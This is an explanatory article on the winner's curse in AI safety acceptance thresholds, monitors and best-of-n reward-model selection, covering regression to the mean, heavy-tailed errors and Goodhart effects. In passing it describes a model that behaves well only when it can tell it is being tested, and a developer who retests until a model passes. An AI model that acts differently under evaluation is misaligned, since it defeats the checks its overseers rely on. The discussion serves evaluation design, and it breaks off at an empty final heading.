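# The winner's curse in safety acceptance thresholds

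## Why items that pass a noisy test are worse than their scores

The winner's curse is the tendency of noisy measurements to be too high, on average, for items picked because they measured high. It occurs even when the measurements are right on average across all the items, because an item is more likely to be picked when error raises its measurement.

Economists know the winner's curse from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. It matters for AI safety because many safety decisions have the same form. A developer releases a model when its score on a safety test is high enough. A software agent keeps a change to its own code when a benchmark score goes up. A monitor, a classifier that scores requests, answers or actions, raises an alarm above a set level and ignores everything below it. These are all acceptance gates, which are rules that accept or reject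 an item by comparing its score with a threshold or with the score of the item now in use. People then rely on whatever passed, and they often cite its passing score as evidence of how safe it is.

### The model and its formulas

An item's score is S = T + E, where T is its true value and E is the measurement error. The true value is the quality the test is meant to measure, such as the rate at which a model behaves safely in deployment. The error is due to chance: a test covers only a sample of the situations a model will meet, and the model may do better on that sample than it would on another. A higher score means a safer item, and the gate accepts an item when S is above a threshold c.

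Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The true values in the pool of candidates follow a normal distribution with mean μ. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and are independent of T. Because the mean error is zero, the test is unbiased in the usual sense that one item's scores on many independent versions of the test would average out to T.

How much a score is worth then depends on its reliability, r:

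r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

The quantity r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true values. At r = 1 the scores contain no error, and at r = 0 all the items are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses the same quantity in a general model of how errors pass through hiring panels, peer review and machine-learning evaluations.

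The curse comes from a difference between two averages that are easy to mix up. Fix the true value and average over possible scores, and the answer is T. But the person at the gate knows the score and wants the true value. So fix the score at s and average over the items that could have produced it:

mean true value at score s = μ + r × (s − μ)

The error in S is independent of T, so the covariance of T and S is var(T), and the line that best predicts T from S has slope var(T)/var(S), which is r. An item that scores ten points above the pool's average is, on average, only 10r points better than the pool's average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

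The rest is a matter of averaging over the scores that pass. Let SD(S) be the standard deviation of the scores, the square root of var(T) + var(E), and let z = (c − μ)/SD(S) be the height of the threshold above the pool's average, counted in those units. Among draws from a standard normal curve, those above z have the mean

h(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z and 1 − Φ(z) is the area to its right. (The mean is the integral of xφ(x) from z upwards, divided by that area. Since the slope of φ at x is −xφ(x), the integral is just φ(z).) Converting back to the units of the test gives, for accepted items:

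mean score = μ + SD(S) × h(z)

mean true value = μ + r × SD(S) × h(z)

mean error = (1 − r) × SD(S) × h(z)

So the accepted items appear to lead the pool by SD(S) × h(z). A fraction r of that lead is real, and the remaining 1 − r is luck. The part due to luck is the winner's curse, and it is above zero whenever the test has any error.

The exact size of the average error among accepted items depends on the normal curves, but its sign does not. Lazear (2003) proved this in *The Peter Principle* for job promotions with any distribution of ability. Items with a given true value t pass only if their error is larger than c − t. Errors average zero before selection, so removing those below a cut-off cannot make the average negative. This is true for every t, so the average error across all accepted items cannot be negative either.

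### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a large number of candidate models whose true values average 80 points with a standard deviation of 5. The error of the safety test also has a standard deviation of 5, which is roughly what chance produces on a test of 64 pass-or-fail prompts when a model behaves safely 80% of the time. The threshold is 90. (Real percentages stop at 100 and their errors are not quite normal, which the example ignores.)

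The variance of the scores is 25 + 25 = 50, so SD(S) is 7.07 and r is one half. The threshold is z = 10/7.07 = 1.414 standard deviations above the pool mean. At that z, φ(z) is 0.1468 and the area to the right is 0.0786, so 7.9% of the candidates pass and h(z) is 1.866. The apparent lead of those that pass is 7.07 × 1.866 = 13.2 points on average, and because r is one half, their real lead averages 6.6 points.

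| | Share of the pool | Mean score | Mean true value | Share truly at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100% | 80.0 | 80.0 | 2.3% |
| Accepted | 7.9% | 93.2 | 86.6 | 18% |
| Rejected | 92.1% | 78.9 | 79.4 | 0.9% |

The average accepted model scores comfortably above the bar, but its true value is well below it. Numerical integration over the joint distribution gives about 786 passes out of 10,000 candidates, and only about 145 of those (18%) have a true value of 90 or above. The gate also rejects about 83 candidates that should have passed.

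Among models that pass, the weaker ones have much more overstated scores. A model with a true value of 95 passes 84% of the time, and its passing scores are only 1.4 points too high on average. A model with a true value of 80 needs an error of more than 10 points to pass. About one in 44 such models passes, with scores nearly 12 points too high on average. Although they rarely pass, these models add to the overall overstatement because there are far more models near 80 than near 95.

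A second, independent test of the accepted models would lower their average score from 93.2 to 86.6, even though the models hadn't changed. In Lazear's extreme example, a firm promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row, then asks them to do it again. Seven in eight fail, because the first performance was all luck. Conversely, people whom a firm turns down tend to do better afterwards than before. The table suggests the same pattern for the rejected models, whose true value is slightly higher than their score.

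### Worse than the score, better than the pool

The gate in the example works fairly well, even though the accepted models are worse than their scores. They average 6.6 points better than the pool, so part of their apparent lead is real and the rest is error. The share with a true score of 90 or above rises from 2.3% in the pool to 18% among accepted models. Lazear notes that swapping the roles of ability and error in his proof shows that promoted workers are more able, on average, than the workforce they came from.

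The items that pass can be worse on average than the pool, however, if test errors are larger for some items than for others. Suppose half the candidates have a true value of 80 and a test error with standard deviation 2, while the other half have a true value of 75 and an error with standard deviation 10. At a threshold of 90, about 7% of the worse half pass and essentially none of the better half do. Nearly everything that passes therefore has a true value of 75, below the pool's average of 77.5. Arbuzov lists the over-admission of noisier groups among the known effects of a fixed threshold. In safety testing, the worry would be a kind of model that is both less safe and harder to measure.

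The share of false acceptances is a separate measure from the size of the winner's curse. A false acceptance is an accepted item whose true value is below the standard, so the share depends on where the standard lies. If the developer needs a true value of 90, 82% of the accepted models in the example are false acceptances. If the developer needs only 85 and set the threshold at 90 to leave some margin, about 34% are. The scores overstate the true values by 6.6 points in both cases. A gate with enough margin can therefore have a large winner's curse and few false acceptances.

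The effect does not show that anyone chose badly. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the decisions can be the best available even when the estimates of what they will yield are too optimistic. Lazear's promotion model illustrates this. Ability and luck each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a worker is more productive in the harder job only if ability is above 2. A firm that understands regression to the mean sets the bar for observed performance at 4.01, about twice as high as the naive bar. By the formulas above, the workers it promotes have an average observed performance of about 4.4 and an average true ability of about 2.2. The firm was right, on average, to promote them, even though about half of their apparent lead was luck. Raising the bar corrected the promotion decision but made the scores of those promoted more inflated.

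### Clearing a threshold and being the best of several

According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, the term "winner's curse" first appeared in a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the Atlantic Richfield company. They were trying to explain why oil companies were earning so little on drilling rights they had won at auction in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells the argument. Several companies want a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and some far too low, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Thaler distinguishes a severe version, in which the winner pays more than the tract is worth, from a milder one, in which the tract is merely worth less than the winner's expert said. The milder version matters for scores because it requires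 no payment, only an estimate that turns out too high after someone acted on it because it was high. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported the engineers' hypothesis with a formal model and extended it well beyond oil leases.

The effect can also occur without rival bidders. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University showed in 2006 that a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate has the same problem, which they named the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. The expected gap is 1.03 with four options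 and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers options of unequal worth. It compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, because the highest estimate wins, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore overstates its value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does. The best option's overstatement averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on anybody's errors, so the chosen option's overstatement averages zero or more.

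Disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. When the true values lie further apart, the best option wins more often on merit and the disappointment shrinks, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Its figures for this case came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give an expected disappointment of 0.54 instead of 0.22 for true values of −1, 0 and 1, and 0.21 instead of 0.05 for −2, 0 and 2. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the wrong table.

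A threshold is a different rule. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, gave its effect a separate name, after "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. He describes it as the overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses a prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, and he calls it the most general of the three curses. (By the formula for the mean error, the threshold need not even be positive, although a very low one selects so weakly that the overstatement nearly vanishes.)

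With a best-of rule, the overstatement depends on the number of competitors, so a lone candidate's score is not overstated. With a threshold, a model that passes a single test has an overstated score on average, even if no other model was tested, and the size of the overstatement depends on how far the threshold lies above the pool the model came from. A best-of rule also always accepts something, even when every candidate is bad, while a threshold can accept everything or nothing.

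Picking the best-scoring item and applying a fixed threshold also respond differently to errors that the items share. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, there are two equally good options, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the better-looking estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is too high only half the time and the curse disappears, because a shared error doesn't change which option looks better. With a fixed threshold, shared errors still affect the outcome. If a safety test happens to contain easy prompts, all the models that take it score higher and more of them pass. Arbuzov states the general rule that a shift of the whole pool doesn't affect the ranking but changes how many items pass a threshold set in advance.

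The arithmetic is nearly the same for passing a threshold as for being the best of N. In the normal model, when items are selected by score alone, their scores overstate their true values by an average of (1 − r) times their apparent lead. For a threshold, the lead is SD(S) × h(z). For the best of N, it is SD(S) times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which agrees with Arbuzov's formula for model selection. The best of ten models from the pool in the worked example would have an average score of 90.9 and an average true value of 85.4.

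### Chance, bias and gaming

A score can be too high for reasons that have nothing to do with selection, and the remedies differ.

Suppose the test prompts are slightly easier than real use, which adds a constant bias of 3 points to every score. In the worked example, this would double the share of models that pass, from 8% to 16%. The accepted models would have a mean score of 93.7 and a mean true value of 85.4. Of the 8.4 points of overstatement, 3 are bias and 5.4 are winner's curse. If the developer retested the accepted models on fresh, equally easy prompts, their average score would fall to 88.4, which is still 3 points too high because retesting removes the winner's curse but not the bias.

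Bias and the winner's curse can even act in opposite directions. Thaler reports an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in 48 auctions. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2. Similarly, a test that scores items too low on average can still score the ones that pass too high.

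Some errors differ from item to item but recur each time an item is tested, which puts them between pure chance and constant bias. For example, a language model that grades other models may score one candidate too high and another too low because of their styles. This affects selection in the same way as chance error, since a candidate whose style the grader favors is more likely to win. But repeating the test with the same grader will not reveal the error, and adding similar graders reduces it only so far. Arbuzov calculates the effect for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models. A single judge overstates the winner by 2.09 units of log-odds (the scale on which he measures quality). Ten judges with unrelated preferences reduce that to 0.66, while ten whose preferences correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and no number of such judges gets it below 0.89.

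Gaming is different because the item, or its maker, responds to the test. A developer might train a model on prompts like those in the test, or a model might behave well only when it can tell that it is being tested. In an earlier version of *The Peter Principle*, Lazear compared the two explanations for promotions. Workers may perform worse after promotion because they slack off once the prize is gone, or because their earlier results were partly luck. He concluded that the luck explanation always holds, while slacking off depends on how the firm pays people.

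A longer safety test reduces chance error, and therefore the winner's curse, but it doesn't stop a model from gaming a test it recognises. A drop in performance after acceptance is poor evidence of gaming by itself, because some drop is expected from the winner's curse alone. It makes more sense to compare the observed drop with the drop that the test's reliability predicts.

### The Bayesian objection

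Many Bayesian statisticians would say that the winner's curse affects only people who take scores at face value. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an assumed distribution of true values in the pool, and combines it with an item's score to get a posterior, the distribution of that item's true value given its score. In the normal model, the posterior mean is the earlier expression, μ + r × (s − μ). If the prior is right, an estimate reported this way has no winner's curse.

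A Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst picked the quantity beforehand or after seeing the results. The classic statement of this point is Philip Dawid's, from 1994, quoted in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008). In the threshold case, the gate accepts every item that scores exactly 93, so it doesn't change the mix of true values among those items, and their average true value is what it would have been with no gate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) contains a formal theorem to this effect for cases where selection acts on true values and data jointly. The 2026 version adds a simulation of 10,000 experiments in which only results that cleared a significance threshold counted. The raw estimates of the survivors were too high on average, but the posterior means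 were not, at any threshold, when the prior matched the distribution that had produced the true effects.

Thaler makes the equivalent point about auctions, where the curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, because a rational bidder considers what the prize is worth if the bid wins. People find that surprisingly hard. Thaler describes an experiment in which students bid for a company whose value to its present owner could be anything from $0 to $100 a share, and which would be worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knew the value and accepted any bid at or above it. A bid of $60 therefore succeeds only when the company is worth $60 or less to the owner. Its average value in those cases is $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 a share on average. Every positive bid has an expected loss for the same reason. After 20 rounds with feedback and real payments, 5 of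 69 business students had learned to bid a dollar or less.

The objection is correct for a posterior mean, but the number usually compared with the threshold is the raw test score. A raw score is unbiased for a fixed true value, but it is not a posterior mean, and the difference changes decisions at a gate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, says that the adjustment mostly won't change which option is chosen. That is true when the options are equally noisy, because their order stays the same, but not when each option must clear a fixed threshold. In the worked example, a score of 90 corresponds to an expected true value of 85, and a model would need a score of 100 for its posterior mean to reach 90.

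The correction depends on the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and commenters on the essay ask much the same. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) traces selection bias in Bayesian estimates to poor priors, using an example of Dawid's in which an analyst reports a measurement only when it is above zero. If the true value is zero and the error has a standard deviation of 1, the reported measurements average 0.8. A very wide prior, which someone who knows nothing about the true value might choose in order to be neutral, amounts to assuming that r is close to 1. It hardly changes the score, so nearly all of the selection bias remains.

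A prior can also be precise but wrong. Suppose the developer in the worked example believes the candidates average 85, perhaps because the previous generation did, when they really average 80. The accepted models' adjusted scores will then average 89.1 against a true 86.6, which is closer than the raw 93.2 but still 2.5 points too high. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, calls the dependence on the prior disturbing. In his example of drug compounds with a reliability of one fifth, the best-looking compound's estimated effect is a fifth of its measured effect, however many others it beat. If the analyst also treats the compounds' average as unknown and estimates it from the data, the other compounds' results do affect the estimate. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, recommends this kind of layered prior to recover part of the ordinary intuition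 about selection, and declines to call either school wrong.

Even a perfect prior is not enough if the items tested are not fresh draws from the pool. Yekutieli cites work by Mandel and Rinott that separates experiments that each have a newly drawn true value from experiments that all share one. When the true value is shared, selection does change the Bayesian answer. This is the case when a developer retests the same model until it passes and reports only the last score. With enough retries and independent errors, every model eventually passes, so the accepted models' true scores average 80, the same as the pool, while their reported scores are all above 90.

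## What happens when the threshold is raised or the test is noisier

If accepted models are worse than their scores suggest, the obvious responses are to raise the threshold or make the test less noisy. In the normal model, both increase the average true value of accepted models. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 90 to 95 lifts that average from 86.6 to 88.8, but it also increases the overstatement from 6.6 points to 8.8. Halving the standard deviation of the test error, with the threshold still at 90, lifts the average to 89.8.

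A stricter threshold can yield worse items, and a noisier test can yield better ones, depending on how the test's errors are distributed and what the gate's owner holds fixed.

### More noise at a fixed acceptance rate

Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, separate two situations. In the first, the owner accepts a fixed share of candidates, such as the top 8%, and moves the threshold to match. In the second, the threshold is fixed, so the acceptance rate changes with the noise. In both cases, Lu and Smits make the test noisier by multiplying every item's error by the same factor.

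At a fixed acceptance rate, reducing the test's noise never makes the accepted items worse as a group. Lu and Smits prove this for any joint distribution of true value and error, including errors that depend on the true value. For any two noise levels, there is a true value above which items are at least as likely to pass the less noisy test as the noisier one, and below which they are at most as likely. Since both tests pass the same number of items, switching to the less noisy one can only replace worse items with better ones. So the average true value of the accepted items cannot fall, and neither can the share that meets whatever standard the owner has in mind.

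In the worked example, halving the test's error while still accepting 7.9% of candidates raises the average true value of the accepted candidates from 86.6 to 88.3. The owner has to lower the threshold from 90 to 87.9 to keep accepting that many, because a less noisy test produces fewer high scores. If the owner leaves the threshold at 90, the pass rate drops to 3.7%, which could look like a decline in the candidates even though only the test has changed.

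The proof covers scaling an existing error up or down, but not adding a new kind of error. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) show in *Screening Dominance* that adding a two-valued error, like a coin toss, can sometimes improve a screening.

### More noise at a fixed threshold

Suppose 100 models take a test with a threshold of 68. The true value is 60 for eight models, 75 for 40 and 90 for 52. A test without error accepts the 92 models in the two upper groups, whose true values average 83.5.

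The test now has an error of +10 for a quarter of the models in each group, −10 for another quarter and zero for the rest. Two of the models at 60 pass, ten of the models at 75 fail, and all the models at 90 still pass. The average for the accepted models rises to 83.9.

The noisy test is nevertheless worse, because it accepted two models it should have rejected and rejected ten that were good enough. The average rose because those ten, though above the threshold, were below the average of the accepted group. Lu and Smits measure the damage by selection loss, which adds up the distance between the item's true value and the threshold for every wrong decision. Here each of the ten wrong rejections adds 7 points and each of the two wrong acceptances adds 8, for a total of 86. Selection loss never falls as noise grows, because scaling up an error leaves wrong decisions wrong and can make correct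 ones wrong.

Lu and Smits show that, for independent normal values and errors, noise can raise the accepted average only if an error-free test would accept more than about 79.95% of the pool. In that case, the average rises until noise has lowered the acceptance rate to that figure, then falls as noise increases further. The gain is usually small. With the worked example's pool and a threshold of 72, an error-free test accepts 95% of the models, with an average true value of 80.6. An error with a standard deviation of 8 reduces the acceptance rate to 80% and raises the average to 80.9.

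The critical rate changes when an item's error is correlated with its quality. If better items tend to have more favourable errors, the accepted average can rise with noise whenever an error-free test would accept more than half the pool. If they tend to have less favourable errors, it can rise even when such a test would accept less than half.

A gate that accepts one candidate in twelve is far from this range, but a final check that nearly every model passes and a monitor that allows almost all requests are both well inside it. For such gates, the average quality of what passes is a poor measure of how well the gate works, because that average can rise while the gate makes more mistakes.

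### A higher bar that lowers quality

A stricter threshold is not always better. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) gives a counterexample in which a journal receives papers whose true grades are C+ (10%), B− (40%), B+ (40%) and A− (10%). Referees grade 80% of the papers correctly and the rest either two steps too high or two steps too low, with equal probability.

An editor who publishes every paper graded A− or better accepts 13% of the papers, and nine in thirteen of those deserve an A−. If the editor raises the bar to A, they accept only 5%, and just one in five of those deserves an A−. The rest are B+ papers that the referees happened to grade too high.

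No paper in the pool deserves an A, so raising the threshold to A excludes the correctly graded A− papers and accepts only papers that were graded too high. Those errors can happen to B+ papers as well as A− papers, and the pool has four times as many B+ papers.

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any pool whose true values are bounded and not all equal, some symmetric, independent error can make a higher threshold lower the average true value of the accepted items. The error can be rare. Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the test is exact for 98% of items but adds 100 points to 1% and subtracts 100 from another 1%. At a threshold of 90, the accepted items have an average true value of 90.8. At a threshold of 100, only the items with the extra 100 points are accepted, and their average true value is 50, the same as the whole pool's.

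Raising the threshold can lower the quality of what passes only when the threshold is high. If the test can underestimate by at most 10 points, raising the threshold cannot lower quality as long as the new threshold is more than 10 points below the pool's average. Any drop in quality is also no larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible errors.

Raising the threshold never lowers the average true value of accepted items if the errors are independent and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of their density never bends upwards. The normal distribution meets the second condition. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with such errors a higher score never implies a lower expected true value, whatever the pool looks like. If two items have the same score but one is truly worse, the worse item must have had the larger error. When errors are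 log-concave, each further point of error is at least as hard to get as the last, so a higher score is never more likely to have come from the worse item.

### Light and heavy tails

When thresholds are very high, the winner's curse depends on the error's upper tail, meaning how quickly the chance of a large error shrinks as the error gets larger. A tail is heavy if this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Fewer than 1% of normal errors that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. If the errors instead follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, about half do.

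In this example, half the items in a pool have a true value of 80 and half have 90. The table shows how many 90s are accepted for each 80 accepted under three kinds of error, all independent of the true value and with a standard deviation of 5.

| Error distribution | Threshold 90 | Threshold 95 | Threshold 100 | Threshold 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22 | 118 | 718 | 32,000 |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
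| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tail) | 25 | 13 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

The heavy-tailed test is the best of the three at a threshold of 90 and by far the worst at 110. All three have the same reliability, so the owner could not tell from reliability alone which one is in use.

An item with a true value of 80 needs an error of more than 30 points to score above 110, while an item at 90 needs more than 20. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error is much less likely than the smaller one. If errors are heavy-tailed, the two likelihoods get closer as the threshold rises, until an extreme score carries almost no information about true value. The Laplace distribution is the borderline case, where needing 10 more points always reduces the probability by the same factor. Gui and colleagues prove that, when errors are independent of true values and true values have an upper limit, the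 expected true value at increasingly high scores approaches the best in the pool, a plateau below it, or the pool's average, depending on how heavy the errors' tails are.

A rate of safe behaviour cannot exceed 100%, and this limit can matter. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case with no upper limit. They prove two results about how the expected true value of items scoring above a threshold t changes as t grows, both assuming that errors are independent of the true value.

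As the threshold rises, the expected true value of accepted systems grows without limit if the error E has a light enough tail and the true values have a finite average and no upper bound. The exact condition on the tail is that P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) tends to zero as t grows, which means that an error above t becomes ever less likely to exceed t + 1 as well.

As the threshold rises, the expected true value of whatever passes approaches the average of the unselected pool if the error has a heavy tail and the true values have a much lighter one. Specifically, the error must be subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The true value T and the error E must also satisfy a second condition, that t^p × P(T > t)/P(E > t) tends to zero as t grows, for some p > 1.

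Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain the difference by looking at how an item is most likely to reach an extreme score. With normal distributions, an extreme true value or an extreme error is so improbable that the score most likely combines a moderately high true value with a moderately large error. With heavy tails, the score is more likely to come from one extreme component than from two moderate ones. If the error has the heavier tail, the extreme component is nearly always the error.

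The decline comes only after an initial improvement. With the worked example's pool of models and the heavy-tailed error from the table, the accepted average is 86.8 at a threshold of 90, 84.9 at 100 and 82.8 at 110. With normal errors it would be 86.6, 91.0 and 95.8. Both calculations assume the scores have no ceiling. The two averages at 90 are nearly the same, so an owner who saw good results there could not tell from the average alone that raising the threshold further would lower it.

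### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are models trained to score answers as a stand-in for human judgment. One was built on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They tested each on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also tested Starling on 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked approximately normal, while Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama text. A heavy tail would allow far higher scores.

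Newer evidence is consistent with this. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the top fifth of scores from a Skywork reward model followed a normal curve in nine further examples, although the rest of the scores did not.

This evidence is about total scores, but the theorems are about errors. A light-tailed total makes light-tailed error likely but does not prove it. We can also infer little from the top fifth of the scores about a gate that accepts one item in ten thousand.

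Measuring a tail well takes a lot of data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimates the tail index of toxicity scores for four language models. The index is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-type tails and negative when there is a hard upper limit. Telling apart two tails whose indices differ by 0.10 takes about 1,570 scores beyond the cut-off for each model, or about 31,400 prompts if the cut-off is the top 5%. A pilot with 2,000 prompts found a difference of 0.28 between two versions of one model, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

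Zhou also found that a ceiling on scores can make their tails look heavy when they are not. The toxicity classifier's scores cannot exceed 1, and on that scale all four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. After a transformation removed the ceiling, the tails were light. The same mistake is easy to make with many other safety scores, because they are percentages or probabilities.

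### Errors that depend on true value

Light-tailed error guarantees improvement only if the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate this condition. They cite earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which optimising too far for a reward model's score lowered true quality. That should not happen with independent, light-tailed errors, so they suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

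In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Items within 1 point of the mean have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and the test measures all other items perfectly. An item with a true value of 3 can therefore never pass a threshold of 6, while an average item can pass with a large enough positive error. As the threshold rises, nearly everything that passes comes from the middle group, whose true values cannot exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of accepted items approaches 0, but it approaches 1, because the best items in the middle group are still the most likely to pass when errors are normal. If every item had the same error distribution as the middle group, the average would grow without limit. So a test that is more accurate for the best items can do worse at a very high threshold than one that is equally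 noisy for all.

The accepted items can also end up below the pool's average. Gui and colleagues show that when errors are normal but their spread varies with true value, items with extreme scores tend towards the true value with the widest spread of errors. In the previous section's example, where models at 75 had noisy scores and models at 80 had precise ones, a threshold of 90 was enough to cause this.

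Researchers often discuss these effects as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs an example of the strong form by pairing low true values with large, heavy-tailed errors. In this example, the true value of accepted items falls to the lowest possible level as the threshold rises. Dependence between true value and error doesn't always have this effect. If the two are jointly normal and true values vary more than errors do, raising the threshold keeps improving the accepted items, whatever the correlation.

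### What to check before raising a threshold

Whoever runs the acceptance test would need to know how errors are distributed near the new threshold, and whether that distribution is the same for good and bad items. They can't learn either from the scores alone, because a high score looks the same whether it comes from value or error.

Items already known to be bad are more informative. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of such items that score above each level. A curve that keeps getting steeper indicates a light tail, a straight line indicates an exponential tail, and a curve that flattens out indicates a heavy tail. If the tail is heavy, the owner should expect that raising the threshold beyond some point will make things worse. To see whether the errors depend on true value, the owner could retest items of different known quality and compare how much each item's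 scores vary. The owner needs an independent measure of true value to find errors that recur at every retest, such as those from a grader's taste in style.

The data also have to cover scores as high as the threshold. Suppose a scoring fault gives 1 item in 10,000 a perfect score regardless of its quality. At a threshold that 8% of items pass, the fault accounts for about one accepted item in 800, and hardly anyone would notice. If the owner raises the threshold until only 1 item in 10,000 passes on an ordinary score, the fault accounts for about half of the accepted items. A sample of a thousand items would probably contain no examples of the fault.

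## Choosing the best of many answers with a reward model

Best-of-n selection gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

Choosing the best of many answers with a reward model is an acceptance gate in which the items are answers and the pool is everything the model might write in reply to the prompt. An answer's true value is its quality as judged by careful humans or, for a maths problem, whether it is correct. The error is the gap between the reward model's score and that true value. This error recurs each time the reward model scores the same answer, as it would with a grader who prefers a certain style.

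### A threshold that rises with n

To win, an answer must outscore the other n − 1, so the threshold is the highest score among those others, which rises as n grows. An answer's percentile, written as a fraction, is the share of the pool that scores below it. The winner's percentile is below u only if all n answers' percentiles are below u, which has probability u^n. The winner's percentile therefore has density n × u^(n−1) and mean n/(n + 1). On average, the best of 4 answers is at the 80th percentile, and the best of 1,000 is at the 99.9th.

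Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the output away from the original model. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the probability that best-of-n returns it, divide by the probability that the original model writes it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the answers that best-of-n returns. At percentile u the ratio is n × u^(n−1), so its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) × log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives

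KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If a fixed threshold accepts only the top 1 in n answers, the accepted answers have a KL divergence of log n from the original distribution. For large n, best-of-n has a KL divergence about one nat lower.

### Half of the lead is error

In the normal model with the worked example's numbers, the scores have a standard deviation of 7.07 and a reliability of one half. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. Multiplying these values by 7.07 gives the winning answer's expected lead in score over the average answer. On average, half of that lead is real and the rest is scoring error.

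| n | KL divergence | Expected maximum | Lead in score | Lead in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 22.9 | 11.5 |

The overstatement grows with n, but so does the winner's expected true quality. In this model, an answer that scores one point higher is half a point better on average, however high the score already is. Drawing more answers can only raise the highest score, so it also raises the expected quality of the winner. Correcting the scores for their reliability would not change which answer wins.

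The expected maximum in the table is always about 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence. If errors were independent and normal, a plot of true quality against the square root of KL would therefore be nearly straight. A curve that bends downwards is evidence of an effect beyond the ordinary winner's curse.

### What makes quality peak and then fall

Quality falls as n grows only if the answers with the highest scores are worse on average than answers with somewhat lower scores. This can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as the previous section explained, or when they are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

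Suppose an answer at percentile u has an average quality of u − u^50/2. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 94th percentile and falls after that, and the very highest-scoring answers have a quality of 0.5, about the same as the pool's average. Since u^k averages n/(n + k) among winners, the expected quality of the best of n is

n/(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 50))

This is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.83 for the best of 11, 0.66 for the best of 100 and 0.52 for the best of 1,000. The winner's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows. Choosing from a few answers mostly avoids the bad ones at the bottom, but choosing from a thousand almost always picks one of the overrated answers at the top.

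### Experiments with a gold reward model

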